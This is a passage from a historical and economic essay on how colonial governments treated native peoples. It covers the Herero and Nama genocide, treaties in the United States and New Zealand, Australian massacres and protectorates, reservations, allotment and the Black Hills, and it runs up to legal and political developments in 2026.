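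In 1897, rinderpest killed most of the Herero's cattle. Many Herero had to work for wages or buy on credit, and traders collected the debts in cattle and land. Washington Monthly's *Heart of Dunkelheit* (2011) lists fraud, extortion and brute force among the ways Germans took native property. Settlers also flogged, raped and killed Herero with little fear of the courts. Historians disagree about whether the loss of land or this violence did more to start the war.

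The Herero rebelled on January 12, 1904, under their chief Samuel Maharero. They killed between 123 and 160 people, mostly farmers and traders, and generally spared women, children and missionaries. Many settlers then wanted revenge more than labor. They locked up any Herero they could find and shipped about 550 men to Cape Town, where recruiters for the Cape's mines later took some of them.

### Trotha's order

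Leutwein tried to negotiate in February, which infuriated settlers and his superiors in Berlin. After he retreated from a battle in April, the General Staff replaced him as military commander with General Lothar von Trotha, who had put down uprisings in East Africa.

On August 11, Trotha attacked the Herero at the Waterberg, a plateau with good water and grazing where perhaps 60,000 people had gathered with their cattle. He had about 1,500 soldiers, 30 guns and 14 machine guns. He meant to destroy the Herero forces in a single battle, but most of the people broke out to the southeast, toward the Omaheke desert. German troops chased them from one waterhole to the next and killed many of those they caught. Around 40,000 Herero died in the desert, many of them from thirst.

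On October 2, Trotha announced that "every Herero, with or without firearms, with or without cattle, will be shot". He told his soldiers to fire over the heads of women and children to drive them away. Historians still debate whether he wanted to kill all the Herero or expel them from the colony, but expelling people into the desert without water was also likely to kill them.

### "We need the workers"

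Leutwein wanted to leave the Herero "politically dead", but he had warned Berlin in February that destroying them would be an economic mistake, because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and laborers. Paul Rohrbach, the official in charge of settlement, also thought the colony was worth far more with its native people than without them. By the autumn, missionaries, several senior officers and many settlers were asking Trotha to stop. Some of these settlers had called for vengeance in January and were now losing the cattle and herdsmen they had expected to have.

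They lost the argument because Trotha took his orders from the General Staff and the Kaiser, not from them, and the treasury in Berlin paid for the war. He owned no farm in the colony and would go home when the fighting ended. He believed in a struggle between races that only force could decide, and told Leutwein that Europeans in South West Africa could do their own work. He also lacked food for prisoners and feared that they would infect his troops.

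Berlin withdrew the order in December. Alfred von Schlieffen, head of the General Staff, had no moral objection to Trotha's aim but doubted he could achieve it, and concluded that the army would have to accept surrenders. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the Kaiser that the policy was unchristian, impractical, bad for the colony's economy and damaging to Germany's reputation. The need for workers was thus one of several reasons for the withdrawal, which came only after most of the people who had fled into the desert were dead.

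### Camps and the ordinances of 1907

The Nama had begun their own war against the Germans in the autumn of 1904, and about 2,000 of their fighters eventually tied down 14,000 soldiers. The Germans sent Nama who surrendered to the same camps as the Herero, despite promises of better treatment.

The army put prisoners to work on railways, roads and harbors. Three-quarters of the Herero prisoners were women and children. Prisoners lived behind barbed wire in makeshift shelters and often had rice or flour but no pots to cook it in. About half of all prisoners died. Of the 2,014 prisoners who worked on the railway inland from the port of Lüderitz, 1,359 died within a year and a half. Estimates of deaths at the nearby camp on Shark Island range from about 1,000 to 3,000.

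The colony was killing its laborers even though it was short of labor. Some army officers saw the problem and asked for better conditions, but the civilian government refused several times. The deputy governor, Hans Tecklenburg, thought that suffering would teach the Herero a lesson and that they would have enough children to make up the losses. As at Potosí, officials treated workers as replaceable, although here no villages were left to send replacements.

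In all, between 40,000 and 80,000 Herero and about 10,000 Nama died. Censuses in the early 1910s counted around 15,000 Herero and 10,000 Nama. The government confiscated all Herero land and sold most of it to colonists. Its native ordinances of 1907 barred Africans from owning land or cattle without the governor's permission and made those over seven carry a numbered metal badge. No employer could have more than ten families on his property. An African without a job or other visible means of support could be punished as a vagrant, much as in California.

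With so few workers left, employers competed for them. Herero men slipped away to better farms, and there were too few police to stop them all. When diamond mining began near Lüderitz in 1908, the companies had to recruit Ovambo men from the far north.

### Why the need for labor did not save them

In *Absolute Destruction*, the historian Isabel Hull (2013) chiefly blames the German army. She argues that its routines led it to seek an enemy's complete destruction as the only real security, and that civilian institutions were too weak to restrain it. On her account, Trotha did not need to arrive with a plan for genocide. Once the Herero had escaped from the Waterberg, the army's ordinary practice was to pursue them regardless of the consequences, and an army that neglected its own supplies was unlikely to provide for captives.

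Jürgen Zimmerer gives more weight to colonial rule and race. In his view, settlers and officials wanted a society in which Germans owned the land and Africans served them under constant supervision. He traces the war of annihilation, the camps and the ordinances to that ambition.

Zimmerer explains the ordinances better, since civilians wrote them and also insisted on keeping harmless prisoners locked up. But Leutwein wanted a subject workforce too, and he opposed extermination for that reason. The desire for such a society therefore cannot by itself account for Trotha's order, which Hull explains better. Hull's explanation does not apply to California, however, because the killers there were mostly miners, stockmen and volunteers with hardly any military training, and regular soldiers sometimes obstructed them.

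In both places, the people who ordered the killing or carried it out were seldom the ones who needed the workers. The mass-killing model overlooks this because it treats the rulers as one group. Fear and revenge also mattered, and they could override even employers' interest in keeping their workers, as they did for many German settlers in the first months of 1904. A people's labor protected them only where those who needed it also controlled the armed men and did not give in to fear or revenge.

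### The German-Namibian declaration

Germany recognized the killings as genocide in May 2021, in a joint declaration with Namibia that the negotiators initialed but their governments did not sign. In it, Germany promised €1.1 billion over 30 years for development in the regions where many of the victims' descendants live. According to taz's *Genozidgedenken in Namibia*, Germany's foreign ministry insisted that no legal claim to compensation followed, and by December 2025 no money had reached the descendants. Many Herero and Nama objected to the sum, the word "development" and their small part in the talks. They also wanted land, much of which still belongs to white farmers.

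At a meeting with traditional leaders on November 30, 2026, Vice President Lucia Witbooi listed what Namibia had gained since then. According to The Rio Times' *Namibia Sets Terms for German Apology* (2026), the payment term is now 23 years, the two sides will review the funding, and descendants living abroad are included. If the total is unchanged, the shorter term raises the yearly payment from about €37 million to €48 million. Government lawyers are checking the text, which the National Assembly must then endorse. Namibia will invite Germany's president to apologize before parliament only after that endorsement. Namibian Sun's *Genocide deal enters 'final stretch'* (2026), published on December 3, reports that the government describes the talks as being in their concluding technical and legal phase.

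The Ovaherero Traditional Authority repeated its rejection of the joint declaration in August, saying the two governments had shut descendants out (Endjala, 2026, *Ovaherero authority vows to fight genocide declaration ‘to the end’*). In October a reparations forum asked German civil society groups to oppose the declaration (Felton, 2026, *Genocide reparations forum asks Germany not to pursue joint declaration*). Another group of chiefs has petitioned the speaker to suspend the debate, and a case before Namibia's High Court challenges whether the declaration is lawful.

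## Treaties and imperial protection, and why they gave way

In California and South West Africa, employers who wanted native workers alive could not stop other men from killing them. Governments promised other native peoples protection by signing treaties with them or ordering settlers to leave them alone. On paper, these promises held whether or not anyone needed native labor.

### Why governments bought land

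In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the legal scholar Eric Kades argues that British colonists, and later Americans, took land by whatever means cost them least. While native nations were strong, that usually meant buying it. King Philip's War of 1675–76 damaged or destroyed more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress to buy native land because war could win only the land itself, which cost less to buy.

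Invented numbers can illustrate Kades's reasoning. Suppose a tract is worth 100 to both sides, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost the United States 40 and the native nation 30. The United States can expect 50 − 40 = 10 from fighting, and the nation 50 − 30 = 20. Both would do better with a sale at any price between 20 and 90. Now suppose the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning and the war would cost it only 10. It can expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will pay at most 20. The nation can expect 10 − 30 = −20, so it might give up the land for nothing. A treaty still spares both sides a war, but its terms depend on how each would have fared in one.

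American law lowered prices further. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could buy land from native nations. This kept private swindlers out, but it also left nations that wanted to sell with only one possible buyer. American negotiators also bluffed, threatened and bribed. Andrew Jackson thought it necessary to keep the bribes secret, because chiefs would lose their influence if their people found out.

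Kades also calls massacres rare, which is hard to accept for California, where public money paid for much of the killing.

In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), Banner concluded that most transfers of native land fell somewhere between free exchange and theft. Carson (2006), in a review with the same title, points out that Banner separated the right to govern land from the right to own it. English colonists generally claimed to govern the country but accepted that native people owned their land until they sold it. After independence, states began selling claims to land that native nations still held, and the buyers wanted courts to honor those claims. By the 1820s American judges treated native nations as occupants whose land already belonged, in a sense, to someone else.

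### How treaty terms worsened

In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling tested whether treaty terms followed the balance of power. He digitized almost 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used a computer to compare the strings of letters they shared. This placed documents with similar wording close together on a scale, which ran from mild agreements, such as promises of peace and friendship, to those that demanded the most land and resources.

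Spirling found that the terms of US agreements with native nations hardly changed after 1871, when Congress stopped the president from making treaties with them. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014), his own summary of the work, dates the change to the 1820s, when a stronger United States could drive harder bargains. He concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

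The date fits the earlier history, since the nations east of the Mississippi had lost their British and Spanish allies by 1819. But the demand for cotton land was rising in the same years, and the wording of treaties cannot separate its effect from that of military strength. The scale also measures only what each treaty required of the native side, not whether the United States kept its own promises.

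### The Cherokees win in court

The Cherokees had both a treaty and a Supreme Court ruling in their favor. In the Treaty of Holston of 1791, the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not ceded. Any American who settled there would lose his government's protection, and the Cherokees could punish him as they pleased. Federal officials were responsible for enforcing such boundaries, and they had already failed to do so elsewhere. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts how General Josiah Harmar's soldiers evicted settlers from treaty land in the 1780s, but more arrived.

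When Georgia extended its laws over the Cherokees, they sued. In 1831 the Supreme Court declined to rule on their complaint. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the Constitution let only foreign nations bring such a suit, and that the Cherokees were instead a "domestic dependent nation".

A missionary, Samuel Worcester, then gave the Court a case it could decide. He lived at New Echota, the Cherokee capital, without the license that Georgia required of white residents, and a state court sentenced him to four years of hard labor. In March 1832, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country and ordered the state to reverse his conviction.

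Georgia ignored the order. The Court had adjourned until the next winter, and federal law gave it no quick way to free a state's prisoner. Jackson, who was now president, wrote privately that the decision was stillborn. By winter South Carolina was threatening to defy the federal tariff, and Jackson's allies did not want Georgia to join it. They helped arrange a pardon, and Worcester stopped pursuing the case and left prison in January 1833. The ruling still stood, but there was no longer a case that might have forced Jackson to enforce it or openly refuse.

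In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and land in the West. The signers believed their people could not survive in Georgia. John Ross, the elected principal chief, rejected the treaty and sent Congress a protest with about 15,000 names. The Senate approved it in May 1836 with one vote to spare. The government had sent no troops to enforce *Worcester*, but in 1838 it sent about 7,000 soldiers and militia to enforce New Echota, and thousands of Cherokees died in the removal.

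Georgians voted in federal elections and Cherokees did not, which helps explain this failure. Distance and a shortage of soldiers do not explain it, since Georgia was close to Washington and the government was able to raise an army when it wanted one.

### Treaties that Congress rejected or overrode

In 1851 and 1852 three federal commissioners signed 18 treaties with native groups in California. The groups agreed to give up most of the state in return for about 7.5 million acres of reservations, along with livestock, tools and teachers. California's legislators objected that the reserved land was too valuable, and the U.S. Senate refused to ratify any of the treaties. It kept the texts secret until 1905. Some groups had already moved to the reserved land and had no legal right to stay there. In 1944 a federal court valued their loss at about $17 million, then subtracted $12 million that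 the government had spent on California's native people.

Congress ended treaty-making with native nations in 1871. Members of the House resented paying for treaties on which only the Senate voted. According to American Indian's *1871*, Congress agreed to honor the roughly 368 treaties already ratified but would no longer recognize any native nation as a power with which the United States could make a treaty. It continued to negotiate for land and passed the resulting agreements as ordinary laws.

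The promise to honor the old treaties also depended on Congress. In the Treaty of Medicine Lodge of 1867, the United States agreed that nobody could take more land from the Kiowas and Comanches unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners claimed to have enough signatures for a sale. Many Kiowas said the interpreters had misled them and the count was false. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900, after changing its terms.

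Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued the secretary of the interior, Ethan Hitchcock. While the case was in the courts, the government gave each tribal member 160 acres and opened more than 2 million acres to settlers. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override an Indian treaty whenever it chose and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith, which made the alleged fraud irrelevant to the case.

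### The Treaty of Waitangi

Britain made one treaty for the whole of New Zealand. There were perhaps 80,000 Māori and only 2,000 Europeans there in 1840, when William Hobson, the first governor, arrived with very few troops. He offered the chiefs a treaty at Waitangi in February, and more than 500 signed it over the following months.

Nearly all of them signed a Māori text that differed from the English one. In the English text, the chiefs gave the Crown "sovereignty", but in the Māori text they gave it *kāwanatanga*, a word missionaries had formed from "governor". The English text guaranteed them undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, while the Māori text guaranteed *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs. A chief could reasonably believe he had accepted a governor for the unruly Europeans and kept control of his own people. Both texts also gave the Crown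 the first right to buy land.

By 1858 the settlers outnumbered the Māori. Britain had granted the settlers a parliament in 1852, and in the early 1860s it gave their ministers control of native policy. Several Māori peoples had chosen a king and stopped selling land. In 1860 the governor accepted land in Taranaki from a minor chief over the objections of a senior one, and war broke out. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the center of the king's support.

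The colonial parliament then authorized the confiscation of land in districts it considered in rebellion. The government took more than 3 million acres, including land whose owners had not fought, and later returned or paid for about half. A new land court broke up communal ownership by naming individual owners, who could sell. By 1911 Māori held about a ninth of the country. The chief justice had called the treaty "a simple nullity" in 1877, and the courts could not enforce it unless parliament had written it into a statute.

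Parliament eventually did so in part. After years of Māori protest, it created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate breaches of the treaty, and in 1985 it allowed claims going back to 1840. A 1986 law on state-owned companies barred the government from acting against the treaty's principles, and the next year the Court of Appeal used it to halt transfers of public land. In 1995 the Waikato people received an apology and a settlement worth NZ$170 million, far less than they had lost. Parliament could still repeal the laws behind these gains. In April 2025 it voted 112 to 11 against a bill to redefine the treaty's principles, after tens of thousands of people had marched in protest.

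### The line of 1763

Britain also restrained settlers by decree. In October 1763, during the war with the nations around the Great Lakes, George III issued a proclamation reserving the land west of the Appalachians for native peoples. He ordered settlers already there to leave and barred private purchases of native land everywhere in the colonies.

Colonial governors and the army had to enforce the line, but many governors speculated in western land themselves, and the army had only a few thousand soldiers to cover forts from Canada to Florida. Washington, who also wanted western land, told his surveyor in 1767 that the proclamation was a temporary measure to calm the Indians. Troops burned settlers' cabins near Fort Pitt in the late 1760s, but the settlers came back. London tried to pay for the army by taxing the colonists, who resisted. It then moved the line westward through new treaties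 and withdrew most of the inland garrisons.

American independence ended the proclamation's authority south of Canada. In Canada it became the basis for later land treaties, and the constitution of 1982 still protects the rights it recognized.

### The committee of 1837 and its allies

In the 1830s the campaigners who had helped abolish slavery in the British Empire turned to the treatment of native peoples. Thomas Fowell Buxton, one of their leaders in Parliament, chaired the House of Commons Select Committee on Aborigines. Its 1837 report described killing and theft of land in southern Africa, Australia and elsewhere. The committee recommended that governors answering to London keep control of native policy, because settler assemblies would be judging disputes involving settlers. It also warned against local treaties with native peoples, since agreements between such unequal parties would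 only cause new quarrels.

The committee could not order anything, so it depended on the Colonial Office and the governors to carry out its recommendations. Buxton and the Quaker doctor Thomas Hodgkin helped found the Aborigines' Protection Society that year to keep up the pressure. The society collected and published reports from missionaries and travelers, and lobbied ministers and members of Parliament. It could embarrass a minister, but a minister who asked about a killing had to rely on the colonial government to investigate, often with the help of the accused settlers.

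### Myall Creek

A governor who wanted to punish settlers for murder still needed a jury to convict them. In June 1838 armed stockmen rode to Myall Creek station in northern New South Wales, where a group of Aboriginal people had been living peacefully. They tied up and killed at least 28 of them, mostly women, children and old men. The station's manager reported the killings, and Governor George Gipps sent a magistrate, who arrested eleven men, all convicts or former convicts. Their leader, a free settler named John Fleming, escaped.

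Landowners paid for the defense. In November a Sydney jury acquitted all eleven men in about 15 minutes. The attorney general, John Plunkett, immediately charged seven of them with killing a child at the station, and a second jury convicted them. The colony hanged them in December. The other four went free because the remaining witness, an Aboriginal station worker named Davey, could not legally testify without swearing a Christian oath.

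The trials showed that a colonial court could punish such killings, but doing so took an honest manager, a determined prosecutor and two juries. Far more colonists were furious about the hangings than about the massacre. Gipps also proposed letting Aboriginal people testify, but the colony's legislature rejected bills to allow this in the 1840s and did not change the law until 1876.

Even the threat of hanging may have little effect if courts rarely convict. On the sheep frontier with costly confinement, the colonizer gained 4 from removal. If punishment meant a loss of 50, he would have to put the risk of it above 8 percent before removal looked worse than the alternative. A settler who knew of many killings and only one set of executions could reasonably think the risk was much lower.

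### The Port Phillip Protectorate

The Colonial Office acted on the 1837 report in Port Phillip, the district around the new settlement of Melbourne. It appointed George Augustus Robinson, who had brought the Tasmanian survivors to Flinders Island, as chief protector and gave him four assistants for a district about the size of Great Britain. They had to travel with Aboriginal people, learn their languages, protect them from violence and teach them to farm.

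The protectors began work in 1839. They could investigate crimes as magistrates but had few police, and they had no power to keep sheep off Aboriginal land. One of them, Charles Sievwright, collected evidence against settlers in the west of the district. In 1842 settlers there killed three women and a child who were sleeping by a creek, and the next year a Melbourne jury acquitted the three men tried for the killings.

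Protectors handed out food at a few stations where people could camp in some safety. Gipps cut their budget when revenue from land sales fell, and pastoralists complained that the stations occupied good grazing land. In 1849 a committee of the colony's legislature recommended closing the protectorate, and it ended that December. Disease, hunger and violence reduced the district's Aboriginal population from perhaps 10,000 in 1835 to about 2,000 by the early 1850s.

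### Why the promises gave way

Distance made protection harder. A letter from Sydney took about four months to reach London, and graziers could occupy a valley before the reply arrived. But the Colonial Office still stopped land sales in Fiji, which was just as remote, in the early twentieth century, though by then it had the telegraph.

The shortage of officials and the settler juries made a bigger difference. Four assistant protectors could not watch hundreds of sheep stations, and when they did find a killer, a jury of his fellow settlers tried him. The British government could have sent more officials and soldiers, but British taxpayers would have had to pay for them. During the New Zealand wars, taxpayers paid for more than 10,000 regular troops, and the government soon began bringing the regiments home and telling the colonists to pay for their own defense.

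Britain could avoid this expense by granting self-government. In the 1850s it gave New Zealand and the eastern Australian colonies control of their own affairs, which sooner or later included native policy. When Western Australia gained self-government in 1890, Britain tried to keep one protection. The new constitution required the colony to spend at least £5,000 a year on Aboriginal welfare, or 1 percent of its revenue once revenue passed £500,000. Gold discoveries soon made the 1 percent expensive. The colony's politicians demanded an end to the requirement, and Britain agreed in 1897.

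Of these causes, settler self-government has the strongest evidence behind it. Britain could limit settlers' demands after its 1923 declaration on Kenya but had much less control over self-governing Rhodesia. But the violence in Australia began before self-government, when governors appointed in London still ran New South Wales, as they did at the time of the Myall Creek massacre. A distant government could also give way while it kept formal power, as Spain did when colonists in Peru rebelled against the New Laws. Self-government removed a restraint that was already weak where settlers were numerous and London was unwilling to pay to fight them.

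### McGirt and the promise of western land

Some broken or forgotten promises regained legal force much later. When the United States removed the Creeks, now usually called the Muscogee, it guaranteed them land in what is now eastern Oklahoma. In the Treaty of New Echota, it also promised the Cherokees that no state would ever include their new land without their consent. Congress later divided the land among individual owners, many of whom lost it to white buyers, and made the area part of the state of Oklahoma in 1907.

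For more than a century, Oklahoma prosecuted native people as if their reservations no longer existed. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom the state had convicted of sexually abusing a child, argued that it had no right to try him. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Congress had broken many promises to the Muscogee, but it had never passed a law ending their reservation, so the reservation still existed for the purposes of the federal law on major crimes. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that the ruling upset a settled understanding.

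Oklahoma courts applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole reservations. Federal and tribal courts took over the affected cases, and KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026) describes the extra work. Nobody had to give back a house or farm. The *McGirt* majority also accepted that Congress could still end a reservation by saying so clearly, a power *Lone Wolf* had given it.

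Other rulings have since limited the decision. In 2022 the Supreme Court let Oklahoma prosecute non-native people for crimes against native people on reservations. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lives and works on her nation's reservation, argued that she owed no state income tax. The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled against her, and in April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, as Bartlesville Radio's *U.S. Supreme Court Not Hearing New Case Regarding McGirt* (2026) reports. Governor Kevin Stitt said this confirmed that *McGirt* covers only major crimes, according to Tulsa Today's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Equal Tax in OK* (2026). But declining an appeal is not a ruling on its merits, so the Court has yet to settle how far *McGirt* applies to taxes.

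In May 2026 Oklahoma's highest court voided an agreement between Tulsa and the Muscogee Nation on criminal jurisdiction because the governor and legislature had not approved it (Owens, 2026, *Oklahoma Justices Void Tulsa-Creek Jurisdiction Settlement*). The state and five tribes are also fighting in federal court over hunting and fishing licenses. A federal appeals court scheduled arguments for November 17 in two more disputes, over whether the Osage reservation still exists and how much authority the Muscogee Nation has over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

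### Victoria's treaty

Australia had no treaty between a government and its native peoples until the state of Victoria, which includes the old Port Phillip district, made one in 2025. It became law on November 13 and took effect on December 12. NITV's *Treaty in Victoria explained* (2026) describes the permanent body the treaty created, Gellung Warl, which began work in May 2026. The body includes an elected First Peoples' Assembly, an arm for recording the history of colonization and another for holding the government to account. The Assembly can make rules on certain matters, such as who belongs to a community, but it cannot veto laws, and the treaty does not affect private land.

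Victoria's parliament put the treaty into effect through an ordinary act, so another act can repeal it. Before the act passed, Hamilton and Hobbs (2025) pointed out that it would have no constitutional protection, and that new governments in Queensland and the Northern Territory had already abandoned treaty talks. The opposition Coalition of the Liberal and National parties promised to introduce a repeal bill within 100 days of taking office. Gooley (2026) reports in *Sole Aboriginal treaty faces potential axe in Australian election* that the Coalition's leader, Jess Wilson, said repeal would save A$1 billion over a decade. Jill Gallagher, who heads Victoria's main Aboriginal health organization, asked Wilson whether she wanted to lead the first government in the world to repeal a treaty. The U.S. Congress had already, in effect, repealed its treaty with the Kiowas in 1900.

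The Coalition won the election of November 28, 2026, by a landslide. Wilson, now premier, plans to replace Gellung Warl with a government department. NITV's *First Nations Department to go ahead* (2026) reports that One Nation, which also campaigned for repeal, will probably hold the balance of power in the upper house. The treaty was still law in early December, when the Assembly's 34 members met near the Murray River for the first time since the election. According to NITV's *'Lots of emotions'* (2026), they hoped to work with the new government, which had not yet set a date to meet them.

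## Reservations and protection boards: survival without power

Settler governments broke many of their promises to native peoples, but they seldom destroyed everyone they had dispossessed. In the United States, Canada and much of Australia, survivors ended up on reservations, with little good land, few weapons and hardly any say in how officials treated them. Most settlers had no use for their labor either.

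By then settlers held the best land and stood to gain little from taking the rest. US officials often placed reservations away from known gold and silver, and Australia's largest reserves lay in deserts and the tropical north. Confinement could also cost less than removal, as in the payoff comparison. And many voters, especially those far from the frontier, objected to massacres.

### The price of war and the price of rations

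In November 1864, Colorado volunteers killed Cheyenne and Arapaho people who had camped at Sand Creek under a promise of army protection. In 1868, the Indian Peace Commission, which Congress had created to end the fighting on the Plains, reported that the war that followed had cost $30 million. It said a year's campaign had killed 15 or 20 Indians, at more than $1 million each. The same year, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, who oversaw federal dealings with native nations, put the war's cost at $40 million.

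In *The Indian Question* (1874), Francis Walker, a former commissioner, compared the cost of war with the cost of food. About 20,000 Sioux collected flour and beef from the government every five to seven days, and these rations cost $1.5 million a year. The $30 million spent on the war would have paid for 20 years of rations. Walker calculated that the whole "peace policy" toward tribes that might fight had added about $3 million a year to federal spending. He admitted that this was blackmail but wrote that it "costs far less than fighting".

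The commissioners had reason to stress the cost of war, because the army wanted to take over their work. But several generals sat on the Peace Commission, and one of them, William T. Sherman, told the secretary of war that 50 hostile Indians could tie down 3,000 soldiers.

The government gave rations to the people it feared rather than those who needed food most, so peaceful tribes received little. As Commissioner of Indian Affairs in 1872, Walker compared the government to a man who gives a robber his whole purse but a deserving beggar only what he can spare. In 1874 his successor reported that six years of feeding had taken the fight out of the Sioux.

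Walker expected the government to become much stricter once settlers had surrounded and disarmed these nations. The Spectator, a British weekly, quoted his warning that those who resisted "must yield or perish". In the 1880s, when most of the fighting was over, another Commissioner of Indian Affairs calculated that the government spent only about $7 a year of its own money to feed and clothe each native person, while each soldier cost $1,000. In the winter of 1883–84, hundreds of Blackfeet in Montana starved after the bison had disappeared and too few rations arrived.

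The cost of war is therefore a better explanation for the rations the government gave the Sioux in 1872 than for the inadequate ones the Blackfeet received ten years later. Public opinion probably mattered more by then. The Peace Commission had called the war after Sand Creek "dishonorable to the nation", and reformers in eastern cities kept up the criticism. Yet the commission also agreed that Indians must not stand in the way of settlement. Such sympathy made open extermination difficult, but it did not secure enough food for Indians, let alone land.

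### Life under an agent

Officials had long presented reservations as a way to save native people. *The Indian Office during the Civil War* quotes an 1856 recommendation to settle them on suitable land and teach them white ways so that they would not be "blotted out of existence".

A federal agent ran each reservation, handing out rations, supervising the schools and deciding who could leave. Walker described how troops could attack without warning any band they found outside the boundary, while the rest of the tribe stayed at peace with the government. From 1883, special courts punished people for religious dances, plural marriage and the work of healers. An agent could also withhold rations from anyone who disobeyed him, and with the bison gone, few families had another source of food.

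Confinement to reservations did not protect people when officials panicked. In 1889 and 1890 the government cut the beef ration of the Lakota, the western Sioux. Many joined the Ghost Dance, a religious movement that promised the return of the bison and the dead. Agents feared an uprising and called in the army, and in December 1890 soldiers killed at least 250 Lakota at Wounded Knee, many of them women and children.

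The government also took children away to boarding schools. The best known opened in 1879 in an old army barracks at Carlisle, Pennsylvania. Staff cut the pupils' hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. Pupils spent about half the day on farm work, laundry or a trade. In 1893 Congress let officials withhold rations from families who kept their children at home. A federal investigation that ended in 2024 identified 417 such schools and confirmed the deaths of 973 children, a minimum because many records are missing.

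### Allotment and the "surplus"

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide reservations into private farms. Reformers in the East believed that owning property would turn Indians into self-supporting farmers, and western settlers wanted the land that would be left over. The act gave 160 acres to the head of a family, 80 to a single adult, 40 to a child and, at first, nothing to wives.

Suppose 1,000 people hold a reservation of 500,000 acres. The 200 heads of families receive 160 acres each, 100 single adults receive 80 each and 500 children receive 40 each, for a total of 60,000 acres. The 200 wives have no claim. The government declares the remaining 440,000 acres surplus, buys them and sells them to homesteaders. If disease had halved the population before the division, the surplus would have been 470,000 acres. Settlers thus gained from a smaller native population, as Wolfe argued.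 According to Nebraska Studies' *Indian Land under the Dawes Act of 1887*, some of the money from surplus land paid for the schools meant to complete assimilation.

The government held each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. After that, owners could sell but also owed property tax, and many lost their farms through debt, unpaid taxes or fraud. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early for people they considered competent.

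Few of the new farms could support a family. *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* notes that most of the land was unsuitable for farming and that Congress often provided no more than $10 a person for equipment. Officials forced some owners to lease their land to outsiders, usually for little money. Census data from 1900 and 1910 suggest that allotment also raised death rates among children and adults.

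Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. *Dawes General Allotment Act* puts the 1934 figure at 52 million and reports that the government allotted 118 of 213 reservations. Native people lost roughly 60 million acres as surplus or through outright cessions, and about 27 million more after the trust on individual farms ended. Allotment also meant abolishing the governments of the Cherokees, Creeks and three other nations, according to DocsTeach's *Dawes Act*.

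Congress stopped allotment in 1934. Dippel, Frye and Leonard point out in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (2020) that this locked more than half of all allotments into trust indefinitely. The land was safer from buyers, but it passed to more heirs with each generation. If an owner of 160 acres has four children, and each child and grandchild also has four, the 64 great-grandchildren each inherit the equivalent of 2.5 acres.

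### The Black Hills

A reservation was secure only as long as outsiders did not want it. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set aside the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux. The treaty required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men before any of the land could be taken. In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills.

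At first, the army kept prospectors out. In 1875 a commission from the Interior Department tried to get mining rights for US citizens. According to the Supreme Court's account, published on FindLaw, the commission offered $6 million for the hills or $400,000 a year in rent. Sioux leaders, who knew about the gold, wanted $70 million. That November, President Ulysses Grant secretly ordered the army to stop resisting the miners.

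Officials next ordered Sioux hunters to return to their agencies by January 31, 1876, although the treaty allowed them to hunt where they were and the winter made the journey impossible. The army then treated them as hostile. Sioux and Cheyenne warriors killed Custer and more than 200 of his men at the Little Bighorn in June, but most of the Sioux had to surrender over the following months. The army took their horses and guns, which left them dependent on government food.

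In August 1876 Congress refused to pay for any more rations until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only 10 percent of the men signed, but Congress made the agreement law in February 1877. The government had begun feeding the Sioux to avoid a war. Once they could no longer hunt or fight, it used hunger to make them give up land. Gold had raised the value of the hills just as the Sioux's loss of guns and horses made the land much easier to take. In 1889 the government broke up the rest of the reservation and acquired another 9 million acres, mostly for farms and ranches.

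The Sioux spent decades seeking a court that could hear their claim. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, made up of the Black Hills' 1877 value of $17.1 million and 5 percent annual interest. The Sioux refused it because they wanted the land. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the unclaimed money at more than $2 billion.

### Australia's protection boards

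Australian governments ran a similar system through protection boards and protectors. In 1869 Victoria gave its board power over where Aboriginal people lived, what work they did, what happened to their earnings and who raised their children. Other colonies and states passed comparable laws over the next four decades. Queensland's 1897 law let officials send almost any Aboriginal person without trial to a reserve, often hundreds of kilometers away. In Queensland and Western Australia, an Aboriginal woman needed official permission to marry a man who was not Aboriginal.

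Queensland employers paid much of a worker's wage to the local protector, who kept it in an account the worker could not use freely. Some protectors stole from these accounts, and the government used the money for its own purposes. In 2019 the state agreed to pay A$190 million to settle a claim by the workers and their families.

Aboriginal reserves were no more secure than American ones. Residents of Coranderrk, near Melbourne, built a successful farm and won prizes for their hops, and neighboring settlers wanted the land. In 1886 Victoria ordered most people of mixed ancestry under 34 to leave the reserves, which removed many of the farm's workers. The government took almost half of Coranderrk's land in 1893 and closed the station in 1924.

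The boards' power over children did the most lasting harm. In 1905 Western Australia made its chief protector the legal guardian of Aboriginal children, with authority that overrode their parents'. From 1915 the New South Wales board could take a child without a court hearing. Officials mainly sought children of mixed ancestry, whom they expected to merge into the white population.

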